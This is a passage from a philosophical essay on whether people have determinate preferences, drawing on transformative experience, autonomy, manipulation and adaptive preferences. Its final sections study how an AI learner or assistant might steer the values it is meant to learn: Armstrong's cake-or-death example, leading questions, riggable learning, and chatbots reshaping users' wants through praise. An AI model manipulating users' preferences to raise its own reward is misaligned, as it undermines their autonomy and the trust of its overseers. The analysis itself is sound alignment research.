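The numbers in the table come from an invented rule, and real people may not follow it. The order in which people learn things might hardly matter over a thousand years, even if it matters a great deal over an afternoon. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. If a wide range of procedures led to roughly the same values, we would not need to pick the best one. He guesses that the values people end up with are fairly sensitive to where they start, but he calls this an empirical question.

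Some doubt would remain even if the routes converged. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, however careful they are. He might still want to say something had gone wrong, even though all the routes agreed. But if the routes were varied and shared no such trap, their agreement would give the client a good reason to listen, and it would be hard to argue that her preference had been underdefined.

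Complete agreement among a person's possible idealised selves may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith notes that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald. One reader of the post on ideal advisers similarly argued that a theory of heaps of sand ought to be vague. What a person really wants could be like this, with clear cases on either side of an unclear middle. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his possible idealised selves to want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about almost everything else.

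The client's possible selves also agree about some things, such as rejecting job C, but they could still split between job A and job B. To show that she had a hidden preference for A or B, we would need reason to think that both routes eventually lead to the same job.

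## Choosing when the choice changes the chooser

The idealised selves who disagreed about the client's two jobs were imaginary, but ordinary decisions also create selves who disagree. Whichever job the client takes may change what she cares about, so she has to choose for her future self without yet knowing what that self will want. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using larger decisions, such as whether to have a child.

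### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul drew wide attention to such decisions with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) illustrates them with a story. Dracula appears at midnight and gives a man a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire, with no second chance. The man has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who all recommend it. One is an old friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting, and who now says that only a vampire can understand the value of being one. The man knows as much as any human can about being a vampire, but he doesn't know what it would be like. He may also wonder whether Dracula's bite has twisted what the vampires want.

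Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what something is like and nothing else could have taught them that. It is personally transformative if it changes what they most deeply care about. A transformative experience, in her strict sense, does both. Becoming a parent can be one. Many people try to decide whether to have children by comparing what life would be like with and without them, but Paul argues that they can't know this in advance. Some parents are surprised to find that the life doesn't suit them. Others are surprised by it too, but becoming a parent changes them so that they welcome it.

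The man does not know how blood tastes to a vampire, or whether he should decide by a vampire's tastes or by his own. A perfect preview would remove only the first difficulty.

### Scoring a life one can't imagine

The first difficulty may be less serious than it looks. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes that he has struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. Someone who can't imagine being a parent can still ask parents how much they value it, and treat their own future response as a risk. In Pettigrew's simplified example, 30% of parents score the experience at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone with no other information should expect

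(0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8

and can compare that with the score for staying childless.

Paul objects that people who decide this way give up their own point of view and become alienated from the choice. Pettigrew replies that he would use the statistics as evidence about his own values, which is different from letting the majority settle a moral question for him. His reply seems right. Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, but as Pettigrew points out, this leaves out everything else that matters about having a child.

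Asking parents doesn't help with the second difficulty, though. A score of 10 shows how much a parent values being a parent, but the person deciding isn't a parent yet.

### Decisions that change how we decide

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised this second difficulty long before, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s. She compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Among small decisions, someone taking a sweet from a bowl of identical ones has no reason to prefer any of them, so she just picks. Ullmann-Margalit called the large ones opting, as when Edward VIII gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. An opter knows that the decision will transform her beliefs and values and that she can't go back. She keeps thinking about the life she rejected, and may judge the life she chose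 against it. A convert may change just as much, but feels that there was never a real alternative.

Weighing costs and benefits normally starts from what a person already believes and wants, but an opter is about to change both. According to *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021), Ullmann-Margalit held that people can't opt rationally but hoped they could still opt reasonably. How they might do so remains an open question.

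A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit (2006), *Big Decisions*, describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He had not wanted to have a boring parent's preferences, but once he had them, he seemed to approve of having them. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that we can simply ask whether he chose rightly: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" His later approval looks like a strong endorsement, since he knew what had changed him. But his earlier disapproval is hard to dismiss as a mistake, since he had predicted the change correctly.

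### The nobleman's promise

If a later self can't simply overrule an earlier one, perhaps the earlier self can bind it. Pettigrew retells the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of Pyotr, a young nineteenth-century Russian count who will inherit vast estates. Pyotr is a socialist, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Pyotr has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes Anna promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel the document, and years later he does ask her.

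Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Normally, the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so Parfit concludes that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, not the man she made the promise to. But a simpler explanation doesn't require treating Pyotr as two people. The young Pyotr wanted the promise as protection against this very request, and it would have been worthless if the request could cancel it.

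Either way, the example is about what Anna owes. It is less clear whether Pyotr's old ideals would bind him if he had never involved her. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision even partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and compares past selves to other people who have made sacrifices for us. He imagines a young woman, Roshni, whose late grandmother put aside her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni could reasonably let that hope tip the balance. Pettigrew argues that people may likewise give some weight to what their past selves wanted, especially if those selves gave something up for them.

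### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew's general answer is to treat a person as a group of selves who live at different times. The current self decides for all of them by choosing the option with the highest weighted average of their scores. For each outcome, only the selves who exist in it count. When someone is deciding whether to have a child, her future self as a parent therefore counts in scoring parenthood but not in scoring a childless life, where that self wouldn't exist.

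Suppose a woman gives parenthood a score of 4 today and childlessness a score of 6. If she has a child, she will come to give parenthood 9. If she doesn't, she will come to give childlessness 7. Leaving her past selves aside, let *c* be the weight on her current self and 1 − *c* the weight on whichever future self comes to exist. Then

value of parenthood = 4*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 − 5*c*

value of childlessness = 6*c* + 7(1 − *c*) = 7 − *c*

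| Weight on the current self | Parenthood | Childlessness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | Childlessness |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | Parenthood |

How the woman and her future selves feel about each life doesn't change from row to row. Only *c* changes, so it determines the result. If she were unsure how parenthood would affect her, she would average over the possibilities using her current beliefs, as in the survey example.

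Pettigrew defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should be no further from anyone's view than necessary. A joint score of 3 for parenthood would be lower than either self's score, and raising it to 4 would bring it closer to both. He argues that if a set of joint scores isn't a weighted average, some alternative is closer to every self. But his argument doesn't settle which weighted average the woman should use.

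He also concedes that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the possible futures. To fix this, he proposes using a description detailed enough to include everything any of her selves will ever care about. Hardly anyone could write one, so in practice the way she frames the decision could still affect the result.

### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew leaves the weights to the current self, and thinks rationality places few limits on them. People's values can adapt to their circumstances, and Pettigrew cites research suggesting that training as a police officer changes people's values. This makes equal weights a problem, even though they might look neutral, because a person can gain by learning to like whatever they are stuck with. For example, a man with one past, one present and one future self could campaign against an oppressive government and win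 modest reforms, which all three selves score at 4. Or he could teach himself to approve of the oppression, which his past and present selves score at 2 and his adapted future self at 9. With equal weights, approval averages about 4.3 and campaigning averages 4, so approval ranks higher.

Pettigrew finds this intolerable. He suggests that people can reasonably give less weight to selves whose values differ more from their current ones, or who share fewer of their memories and beliefs. Becoming a parent would change the woman more than remaining childless would. If she gives her future self as a parent a weight of 0.4 and her future childless self a weight of 0.5, childlessness scores 6.5 and parenthood 6.0.

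This protects people from betraying their values, but it also discourages changes that would do them good. A man who despises music would discount the views of a self who had learned to love it. Idealisation was attractive partly because it could correct that kind of narrowness.

The weights may also change from day to day, which can cost a person money. A theatregoer might prefer one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon. He could pay for a ticket to the first and then pay again to swap it for the second, which he could have had for nothing. Pettigrew denies that this makes the theatregoer irrational, though it resembles the money pump. The theatregoer would lose money this way only if he met exactly that pair of offers, and his morning and afternoon selves share no standard by which other preferences would always have served him better.

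Pettigrew gives the woman things to consider when she sets *c*, but he doesn't say which value is correct. If nothing about her settles *c*, his rule doesn't reveal a hidden preference for either life.

The client's position is worse, because her current scores are unsettled too. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to decide with. Suppose the client's future selves would score job A at 6.0 and job B at 5.8, as before, and count as much as her current self. If she gives income a weight of 0.6 today, job A wins by 6.0 to 5.5, and if she gives it 0.4, job B wins by 5.8 to 5.5. For people like her, Pettigrew suggests working with a whole set of possible scores and averaging each possibility separately, which represents her indecision accurately but doesn't resolve it.

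### Is one self's 9 the same as another's?

The arithmetic also assumes that the woman and her future selves use the same scale. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has argued that we can't compare scores between a person's different selves, and Pettigrew considers several ways round the problem.

One way to compare values between a person's different selves is to have every self give 0 to the worst outcome it can think of and 1 to the best. But then a man with a dark imagination could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by thinking up worse tortures. Another way is to find something whose value doesn't change, such as eating chocolate ice cream, and measure other values against it. This fails because once a woman becomes a mother, any future in which she eats ice cream is also one in which she has her child, and she values that more than she used to.

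She might still be able to say that she prefers chocolate to vanilla by the same amount as before. That would fix the size of a point on the scale, but not where zero is. The position of zero matters because the future parent scores only parenthood and the future childless self scores only childlessness. Adding a point to all the parent's scores would break the tie in favour of parenthood, even though nobody's feelings had changed.

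Pettigrew's solution is to compare changes in value. Suppose that, before having a child, the woman would have scored parenthood at 4 and a dream job abroad at 9. Once she is a mother, she may judge that parenthood's value to her has risen by as much as the old gap between the two. Parenthood is then worth 9 on her old scale, and a second comparison of this kind fixes where her other new scores fall on that scale.

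But she would have to make that judgement from memory, and when she is deciding she can only guess what it will be. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague survey expecting parents before and after the birth. A study like this could show how much people's answers change, but a parent who answers 4 before the birth and 9 after it may be using the scale differently the second time. Rough comparisons are probably good enough when one life is far better than the other, but they are unreliable when the two are close.

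### Selves that an adviser creates

Suppose an adviser can influence the woman after she has a child, so that she gives parenthood 10 instead of 9. With equal weights, parenthood wins by 7.0 to 6.5, and it stays ahead until the weight on her current self reaches 0.6. The adviser has made parenthood the better choice by making her like it more, without correcting any mistake in her current view.

That could be harmless. If he runs a good support group for new parents, the extra point may reflect a better life, and she should count it. If he plans to flatter her every day until she stops missing what she gave up, she has more reason to hesitate. Pettigrew's average treats both cases alike, because it includes how much a self values an outcome but not how the self came to value it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) acknowledges that outside forces can change our values, and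 writes that philosophers have hardly considered what changes in values mean for autonomy.

Giving less weight to selves with distant values offers some protection. The more the adviser raises the future parent's score, the further that future self's values move from the woman's current ones, and the less weight she gets. But if her weight began at 0.4, it would have to fall to a third just to cancel out the extra point. Pettigrew also considers giving no weight to selves whose values are impermissible, such as the man who came to approve of oppression. This would not exclude the future parent, because loving parenthood is not impermissible.

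Asking the woman afterwards may not help either. Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging a nudge by whether it makes people better off in their own view. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Paul and Sunstein's concern that a nudge that leads to a transformative experience may pass this test only because it changed the values of the person judging it. An AI assistant that changes what its user wants could pass in the same way.

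The adviser can't avoid the problem by trying to keep the woman as she is. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks both whether it is wrong to cause someone's transformation and whether it is wrong to try to prevent it. A friend who talks her out of having children affects which future self will exist just as much as one who talks her into it.

### How a life feels while someone is living it

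The philosopher Krister Bykvist takes a different approach in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). He considers a man who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that a person should compare lives only by how he would feel about each one while leading it. Suppose that as a husband the man would score marriage at 6 and single life at 8, and that as a bachelor he would score marriage at 5 and single life at 3. On this view he should marry, because 6 is more than 3, even though he will then wish he were single.

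Pettigrew agrees that a future self's opinion of the life it didn't get should not count. For the same reason, he thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument for doing something. Someone who reads a bleak novel may be glad she chose it over a cheerful one, but only because it lowered her spirits so much that she values the cheerful one even less. She might still have been much better off with the cheerful novel. The client would be glad of either job, but that only shows that the person she became after taking it would prefer it to the other.

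They differ over the current self. Applied simply to the woman's decision, Bykvist's principle sets aside the 4 she gives parenthood today, because she isn't a parent yet. It compares the 9 she would give parenthood as a parent with the 7 she would later give childlessness, so it favors parenthood without needing a value for *c*. But her present reluctance then has no weight in itself, and an adviser who could raise the 7 to 10 would reverse the result. The man who taught himself to approve of oppression would also seem to have chosen well, unless the theory has some other way to exclude him.

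### Reaching for a value

These approaches mostly treat a transformation as the result of a single decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often work their way towards new values gradually. Someone who takes a music appreciation class may find much of the music dull, but she senses that it has a value she is missing and tries to learn to hear it. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she can so far grasp only in part.

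Love can also change people little by little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* points out that neither smiling at a new acquaintance nor having coffee with them is transformative.

Callard's account makes the woman's decision seem less like a guess. If she is drawn to parenthood, she might spend more time with her nieces and notice what she enjoys about it. Paul could reply that looking after other people's children doesn't show anyone what it is like to be a parent. But an aspiring parent doesn't need to know that yet, provided she knows her understanding is incomplete and keeps learning.

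The support group also differs from the flattery because it would help the woman with something she was already trying to do, while the flattery would give her feelings she had never tried to acquire. The distinction isn't always so clear, since someone joining a cult, or the man listening to the vampires, may also believe he is trying to acquire a value he can't yet appreciate.

The client could aspire to success at work or to a fuller life at home. If she comes to love whichever she chooses, she can truthfully say she aspired to it before she had it.

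## When the way a preference was formed discredits it

Pettigrew's way of averaging gives a future parent's love of parenthood the same weight whether a flatterer cultivated it or she learned it in a support group. Most people would trust it less if it came from the flatterer, even if it felt no different to her. This suggests a way to find out what someone really wants without imagining a fully informed version of her. We could take the preferences she has now, discard those with a bad history and trust the rest.

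Philosophers have mostly explored this idea in writing about autonomy, or self-government. They ask which of a person's desires are her own and which come from manipulation, indoctrination or a lack of options.

### Endorsement and the hypnotist

Harry Frankfurt's test for whether a person acts freely depends only on what she wants now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt thinks a person acts freely on a desire if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. The test works well for the reluctant smoker. His craving moves him to act, but he wishes it didn't, so it isn't fully his own even though nobody else put it there.

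Frankfurt's test fails when someone plants the endorsement as well as the desire. A hypnotist might give a woman both a craving for cigarettes and a wholehearted wish to act on it. She would pass the test, but she hardly seems to be governing herself.

Upbringing may have the same effect as hypnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. She wears the clothes her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career and treats her own friendships as unimportant by comparison. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems to identify wholeheartedly with deferring to him.

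We could ask whether the hypnotised woman also endorses her endorsement, but the hypnotist could have arranged that too, and the same problem arises at every higher level. Other philosophers require a person's desires to fit together at every level, and perhaps over her whole life. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) replies that severe conditioning could produce this kind of coherence. A brainwashed woman might spend the rest of her life developing plans that follow from what her brainwashers taught her.

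### Learning where a desire came from

Christman's own test concerns how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
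- her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The hypnotised woman presumably fails the test. She would have resisted if she had seen what the hypnotist was doing, and she fails the second condition if the trance alone kept her from resisting.

Christman's test allows some uses of hypnosis, though. A smoker might pay a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him, and be delighted with the result. Christman argues that for any process that critics say destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to make her choices that way.

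In a later version, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected critically on its history. She might disapprove of it, for example, or be upset by it. The choice blindness experiments didn't test this.

The philosopher Paul Benson describes a harder case for Christman. An eighteen-year-old student does well in her studies and has many friends, but she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and figure. Benson thinks she has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched herself absorbing them.

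Christman could answer that those standards inhibited the student's self-reflection, so she fails the second condition. But Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, doubts that the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine have lost the ability to reflect. If the student can reflect and still wants the right look, she seems to meet the condition. To show that she doesn't, we would have to show that her reflection is distorted in some subtler way, and she might disagree.

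### Bypassed and corrupted reasoning

Alfred Mele, who also thinks history matters, asks whether an influence bypassed a person's ability to assess and control what she values. In an example from his book *Autonomous Agents*, a dean wants an easy-going philosopher to work as hard as her driven colleague, so he has brainwashers secretly give her the colleague's values. The two women now care about the same things and endorse them equally, so they get the same result on Frankfurt's test. They get different results on Mele's, because the colleague developed her values through her own efforts, while the brainwashed woman had no chance to assess hers before she acquired them.

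Yet people can be badly misled even when nothing bypasses their reasoning. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife of infidelity, and Othello draws the wrong conclusion himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that manipulators exploit their target's ability to respond to reasons instead of bypassing it.

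Robert Noggle's account fits Iago better. In 1996, he described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells too much on something less relevant to her choice. Iago gives Othello a false belief, which makes him jealous.

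Noggle's original account does not easily cover a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know exactly what he wants and why he keeps asking, so he hasn't tricked them into believing or feeling anything inappropriate. In 2025, Noggle proposed that pressure of this kind works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. Both trickery and pressure would then lead people into mistakes. That describes some worn-down parents, but others may sensibly decide that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging.

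Philosophers also disagree about whether someone must think the beliefs or reasons he offers are bad to count as a manipulator. This matters more for blaming him than for judging the preference he produces. If an adviser mistakenly believes that job A never involves evening work and tells a client so, the client's preference for job A still depends on a mistake.

When advice comes from an AI system, it is even harder to judge manipulation by the adviser's state of mind. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, which Noggle revised in March 2026, describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever gets users to buy more or stay longer. It could settle on methods we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them deliberately, though neither the algorithm nor its designers intended this. Some philosophers would say that manipulation doesn't require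 intent, and others would say that the algorithm only does something like manipulation. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the view that manipulation is trickery. Klenk thinks a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether his method shows people reasons to do what he wants, and on that view an algorithm built without such a concern can manipulate.

We can ask whether a user's new preference is her own without settling whether the chatbot that influenced it counts as a manipulator. Suppose a chatbot learns to praise ambition because praise keeps people talking, and the client comes to care more about income as a result. Her preference changed because of praise that had nothing to do with whether job A would suit her.

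### Persuasion that would work for anything

*On the limits of idealized values* reports another test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman. The test counts against any attempt at persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. For example, if a fiery speaker could talk his audience into anything, they have reason to distrust their new enthusiasm for his cause. The test would also count against letting social security numbers influence what students would pay for wine, because the same numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard.

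But a woman who loves her home town would probably have loved a different one if she had grown up there. Few of us would conclude that she doesn't really love her home town, or that she should try to stop. People's attachment to their families is similar.

The reason to distrust such influences is also less clear for preferences than for beliefs. Someone who can convince people of anything is a poor guide to the facts, because people would believe him whether or not he was right. But the woman's attachment to her home town can't be unreliable in the same way if nothing independent of her makes it the right one to love.

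Some influences that do depend on their content are troubling too. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce such bliss that regular users come to think time spent in them is the highest good. The machines wouldn't have this effect if they produced boredom. A user's new view might come from addiction or from discovering how good such experiences are for her, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

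### The fox and the grapes

The way a preference formed can be suspect even if nobody tried to influence it. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would find no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he doesn't want them, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

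Adaptation of this kind differs from learning. A fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour would be responding to the grapes themselves, and would have no reason to climb a ladder if someone brought one. The fox in the fable might want the grapes after all once he had a ladder. Elster thinks this fox's preference changes unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

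Elster did not object to character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their circumstances. A pianist with a permanently injured hand, for example, might work at becoming a keen teacher. She and the fox both change what they want because they have lost an option. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never adequately explains why only the fox's change is bad.

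Colburn finds three explanations in Elster's work. Elster calls the fox's change "purely causal", but the pianist's change presumably has causes too. Elster also says the fox's change happens unconsciously, but we also become hungry or sleepy unconsciously, and hardly anyone thinks those desires threaten our autonomy.

Elster's remaining suggestion is that the pianist's wants follow her preferences about what to want, while the fox's follow lower drives. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. If preferences about preferences always had authority, she should try to overcome her reluctance. Friedman suggests that the reluctance may be more truly hers than the wish.

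In Colburn's own view, adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that their explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has them. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he admitted he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. But the pianist can say openly that she took up teaching because of her hand, and still love teaching.

### Adapting to deprivation

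Some people adapt to bad circumstances without hiding the reason from themselves. Martha Nussbaum writes about poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women who depend on men have to put up with. She knew she depended on her husband and gave that as part of her explanation. Her reasons don't seem covert, yet it would be odd to treat her staying as proof that she wanted that kind of marriage.

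Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen focus on preferences formed by lifelong habituation. The fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, so we have some idea what he would want if he could reach them. A woman who grew up expecting violence in marriage may never have wanted anything better, so there may be no earlier preference to restore.

Philosophers disagree about whether women in such circumstances lack autonomy. Friedman argues that a woman who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious convictions can be autonomous if those convictions are what she cares about most. But Friedman considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy.

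Uma Narayan describes a community of Sufi women in India who veil in public and live largely in seclusion. They know this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they value the modesty and social standing they associate with it. Narayan warns against treating such women as dupes.

Serene Khader avoids the dispute by not treating lost autonomy as the problem. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and we believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions. A woman's preference for staying with a violent husband could meet this definition even if she reasons perfectly well.

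Khader also warns outsiders against seeing adaptive preferences where there are none. A woman may be choosing the best of several bad options. She might risk HIV because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. Khader therefore wants outsiders and the women they hope to help to work out together what flourishing requires.

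Khader's approach gives aid workers practical guidance, but it relies on a standard other than preference. A woman might want to serve her husband even if it ruined her health. To call that preference adaptive, we need some idea of a good life that doesn't come from what she wants now. We could ask what she would want after examining her preference in better conditions, but then we need to know which conditions are better. Khader's answer again refers to flourishing. Khader admits that some people don't prefer flourishing at all, and finds these cases difficult.

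We may still be right to help someone whose preferences are bad for her. But if "bad for her" means they prevent her from flourishing, this doesn't show that she really wants something else, because a person can wholeheartedly want something that makes her worse off.

Other philosophers object that autonomy still matters. According to the review, Khader moves too quickly from claiming that it is wrong to urge people to abandon their cultures to claiming that their preferences are autonomous. Terlazzo argues that a perfectionist account, which judges preferences by an ideal of the good life, can respect people in one way but not in another.

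### Changing values legitimately

Khader's standard can also miss a bad history if the preference itself is harmless. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, illustrates the problem with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he begins to enjoy the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Loving jazz is compatible with flourishing, so the problem must be how Elsa came to love it.

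In a series of posts that includes *Premise one* (2023), Ammann calls Daniel's change in preferences legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Ammann proposes judging such a change by how far the person determines the process for herself and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point, but the cult made it hard for Elsa to turn back. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the system served the company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

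Ammann offers this only as a starting point, and parenthood shows why it may need refining. New parents who dislike how they are changing can't slow the process or go back to being childless, yet few people would call a mother's love for her child illegitimate for that reason. Freely choosing to begin may sometimes be enough to make the resulting preference legitimate, but it may not distinguish parenthood from Elsa's case, since she may also have joined the cult freely.

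Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* uses this distinction to argue that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. A music service that noticed Daniel's boredom and never played him jazz again would respect his tastes as they were while making it harder for him to develop new ones.

### The client's advisers

The two honest advisers who see the client about jobs A and B differ only in whether they start with income or family. To see what the tests can do, we can add a third adviser, who secretly earns a commission if the client takes job A. He lies to her, saying the evening work will soon stop, and suggests her doubts show a lack of confidence. We assume she endorses her choice whichever adviser she sees.

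| Test | Honest adviser, either order | Adviser with a hidden commission |
|---|---|---|
| She endorses the preference now | Passes | Passes |
| She would not feel alienated on learning its history | Depends on her reaction | Probably fails |
| The influence did not bypass her reasoning | Passes | Passes |
| The influence did not lead her into a mistake | Unclear | Fails |
| The method would not work for any content | Fails | Probably fails |
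| The preference is compatible with basic flourishing | Passes | Passes |
| She could direct or stop the process | Passes | Doubtful |

The tests give several good reasons to distrust a preference that comes from the third adviser. They also partly address the worry that her endorsement counts for little because an adviser produced it. Even if an honest adviser helped produce it, he did so by raising true considerations that she was free to question.

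The tests are much less useful for choosing between the honest advisers. Suppose the client prefers job A and then learns that she would have preferred job B if the conversation had begun with family. Whether or not this alienates her from her preference for job A, she would probably have reacted the same way if she had preferred job B and learned that a different opening would have led her to prefer job A. Christman's test could separate the two preferences only if her reactions differed, for instance if she would wish she had started with family whichever adviser she had seen.

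Noggle's standard for attention has a different problem. By that standard, the income-first adviser misleads her if he makes her dwell on money more than its relevance deserves. But its relevance depends on how much weight she gives it, and she hadn't settled that when she came to him.

The content test counts against both honest advisers, because an adviser who began with prestige might have made her care more about prestige. But every adviser has to begin somewhere. That doesn't excuse exploiting the order, just as the inevitable bumping on a crowded train doesn't excuse shoving someone. An adviser who starts with money to steer her towards job A treats her worse than one who does so out of habit. Yet she might hear the same words and think the same thoughts in both cases, so it would be strange if her preference for job A were her own in only one of them.

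A stricter test might require advisers to give both subjects equal attention. Suppose an adviser alternates between five considerations for caring more about income and five for caring more about family. As before, each one moves her weight for income by 0.02, or by 0.01 if it goes against her leaning. The first income consideration raises her weight from 0.50 to 0.52, and the first family consideration lowers it to 0.51. Each further pair adds another 0.01, so she ends at 0.55 and prefers job A. If the adviser begins with family instead, she ends at 0.45 and prefers job B. Tossing a coin to decide which subject comes first would be fair, but her preference would then depend on the toss.

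Discrediting the way a preference was formed doesn't rule out the preference itself, either. If the client learns about the commission, she has good reason to reconsider job A. But she might also have come to prefer job A by talking to the honest adviser who starts with income, so learning about the commission doesn't show that she really wanted job B.

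## When the one learning a preference can steer it

An adviser can have a reason to steer a client even without an outside interest, such as a hidden commission if she takes job A. Suppose an AI assistant is scored on how well it satisfies whatever she turns out to want, and job A is much easier to secure than job B. The assistant will score better if she turns out to want job A, so it has a reason to begin by asking about income if that makes her more likely to choose it.

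Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrated the problem with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks people are equally likely to want cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask first, though it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1 point. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and counts each death as half a point. Three deaths are then worth 1.5 points, so the agent doesn't ask.

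An agent that does ask can still try to get a convenient answer. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use leading questions, or pick a hypothetical case that pushes them towards the general principle it wants. People can bias each other's answers in all these ways by accident, but here the agent has a motive to do it.

### A child asks for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory. A learner alternates between taking an action and observing what follows, for a fixed number of turns. The complete record of actions and observations is called a history. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation. The learner does not know which environment it is in, but starts with a probability for each.

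A reward function gives every complete history a number, and stands for what someone wants. A learning process gives the probability that each reward function *R* is the right one after a history *h*:

P(*R* | *h*)

This definition is deliberately broad and even covers a learner that writes "cake" on the ground and then treats the writing as proof that people want cake. Armstrong and colleagues looked for conditions that would separate real learning from cases like this.

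The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the banker reward function gives 10 points and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child can ask only one parent, who always gives a definite answer. Whichever parent she asks, she becomes certain that the reward function for the career they name is the right one.

Whether this counts as learning depends on what she believes about her parents beforehand.

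| What the child believes | Chance that her mother says banker | Chance that her father says banker | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Her parents' answers are independent, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

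In the bottom row, the child chooses her career by choosing a parent. In the other two rows, she can't make either career more likely, and she has something to find out only when her parents agree.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable

A learning process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts outside the learner's control. More exactly, there must be a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment *E*, and the learner's view of the reward function must follow from its view of the environment:

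P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *E*) × P(*E* | *h*)

The sum covers every possible environment. The learner's actions can affect how much it learns about its environment, but not which environment it is in.

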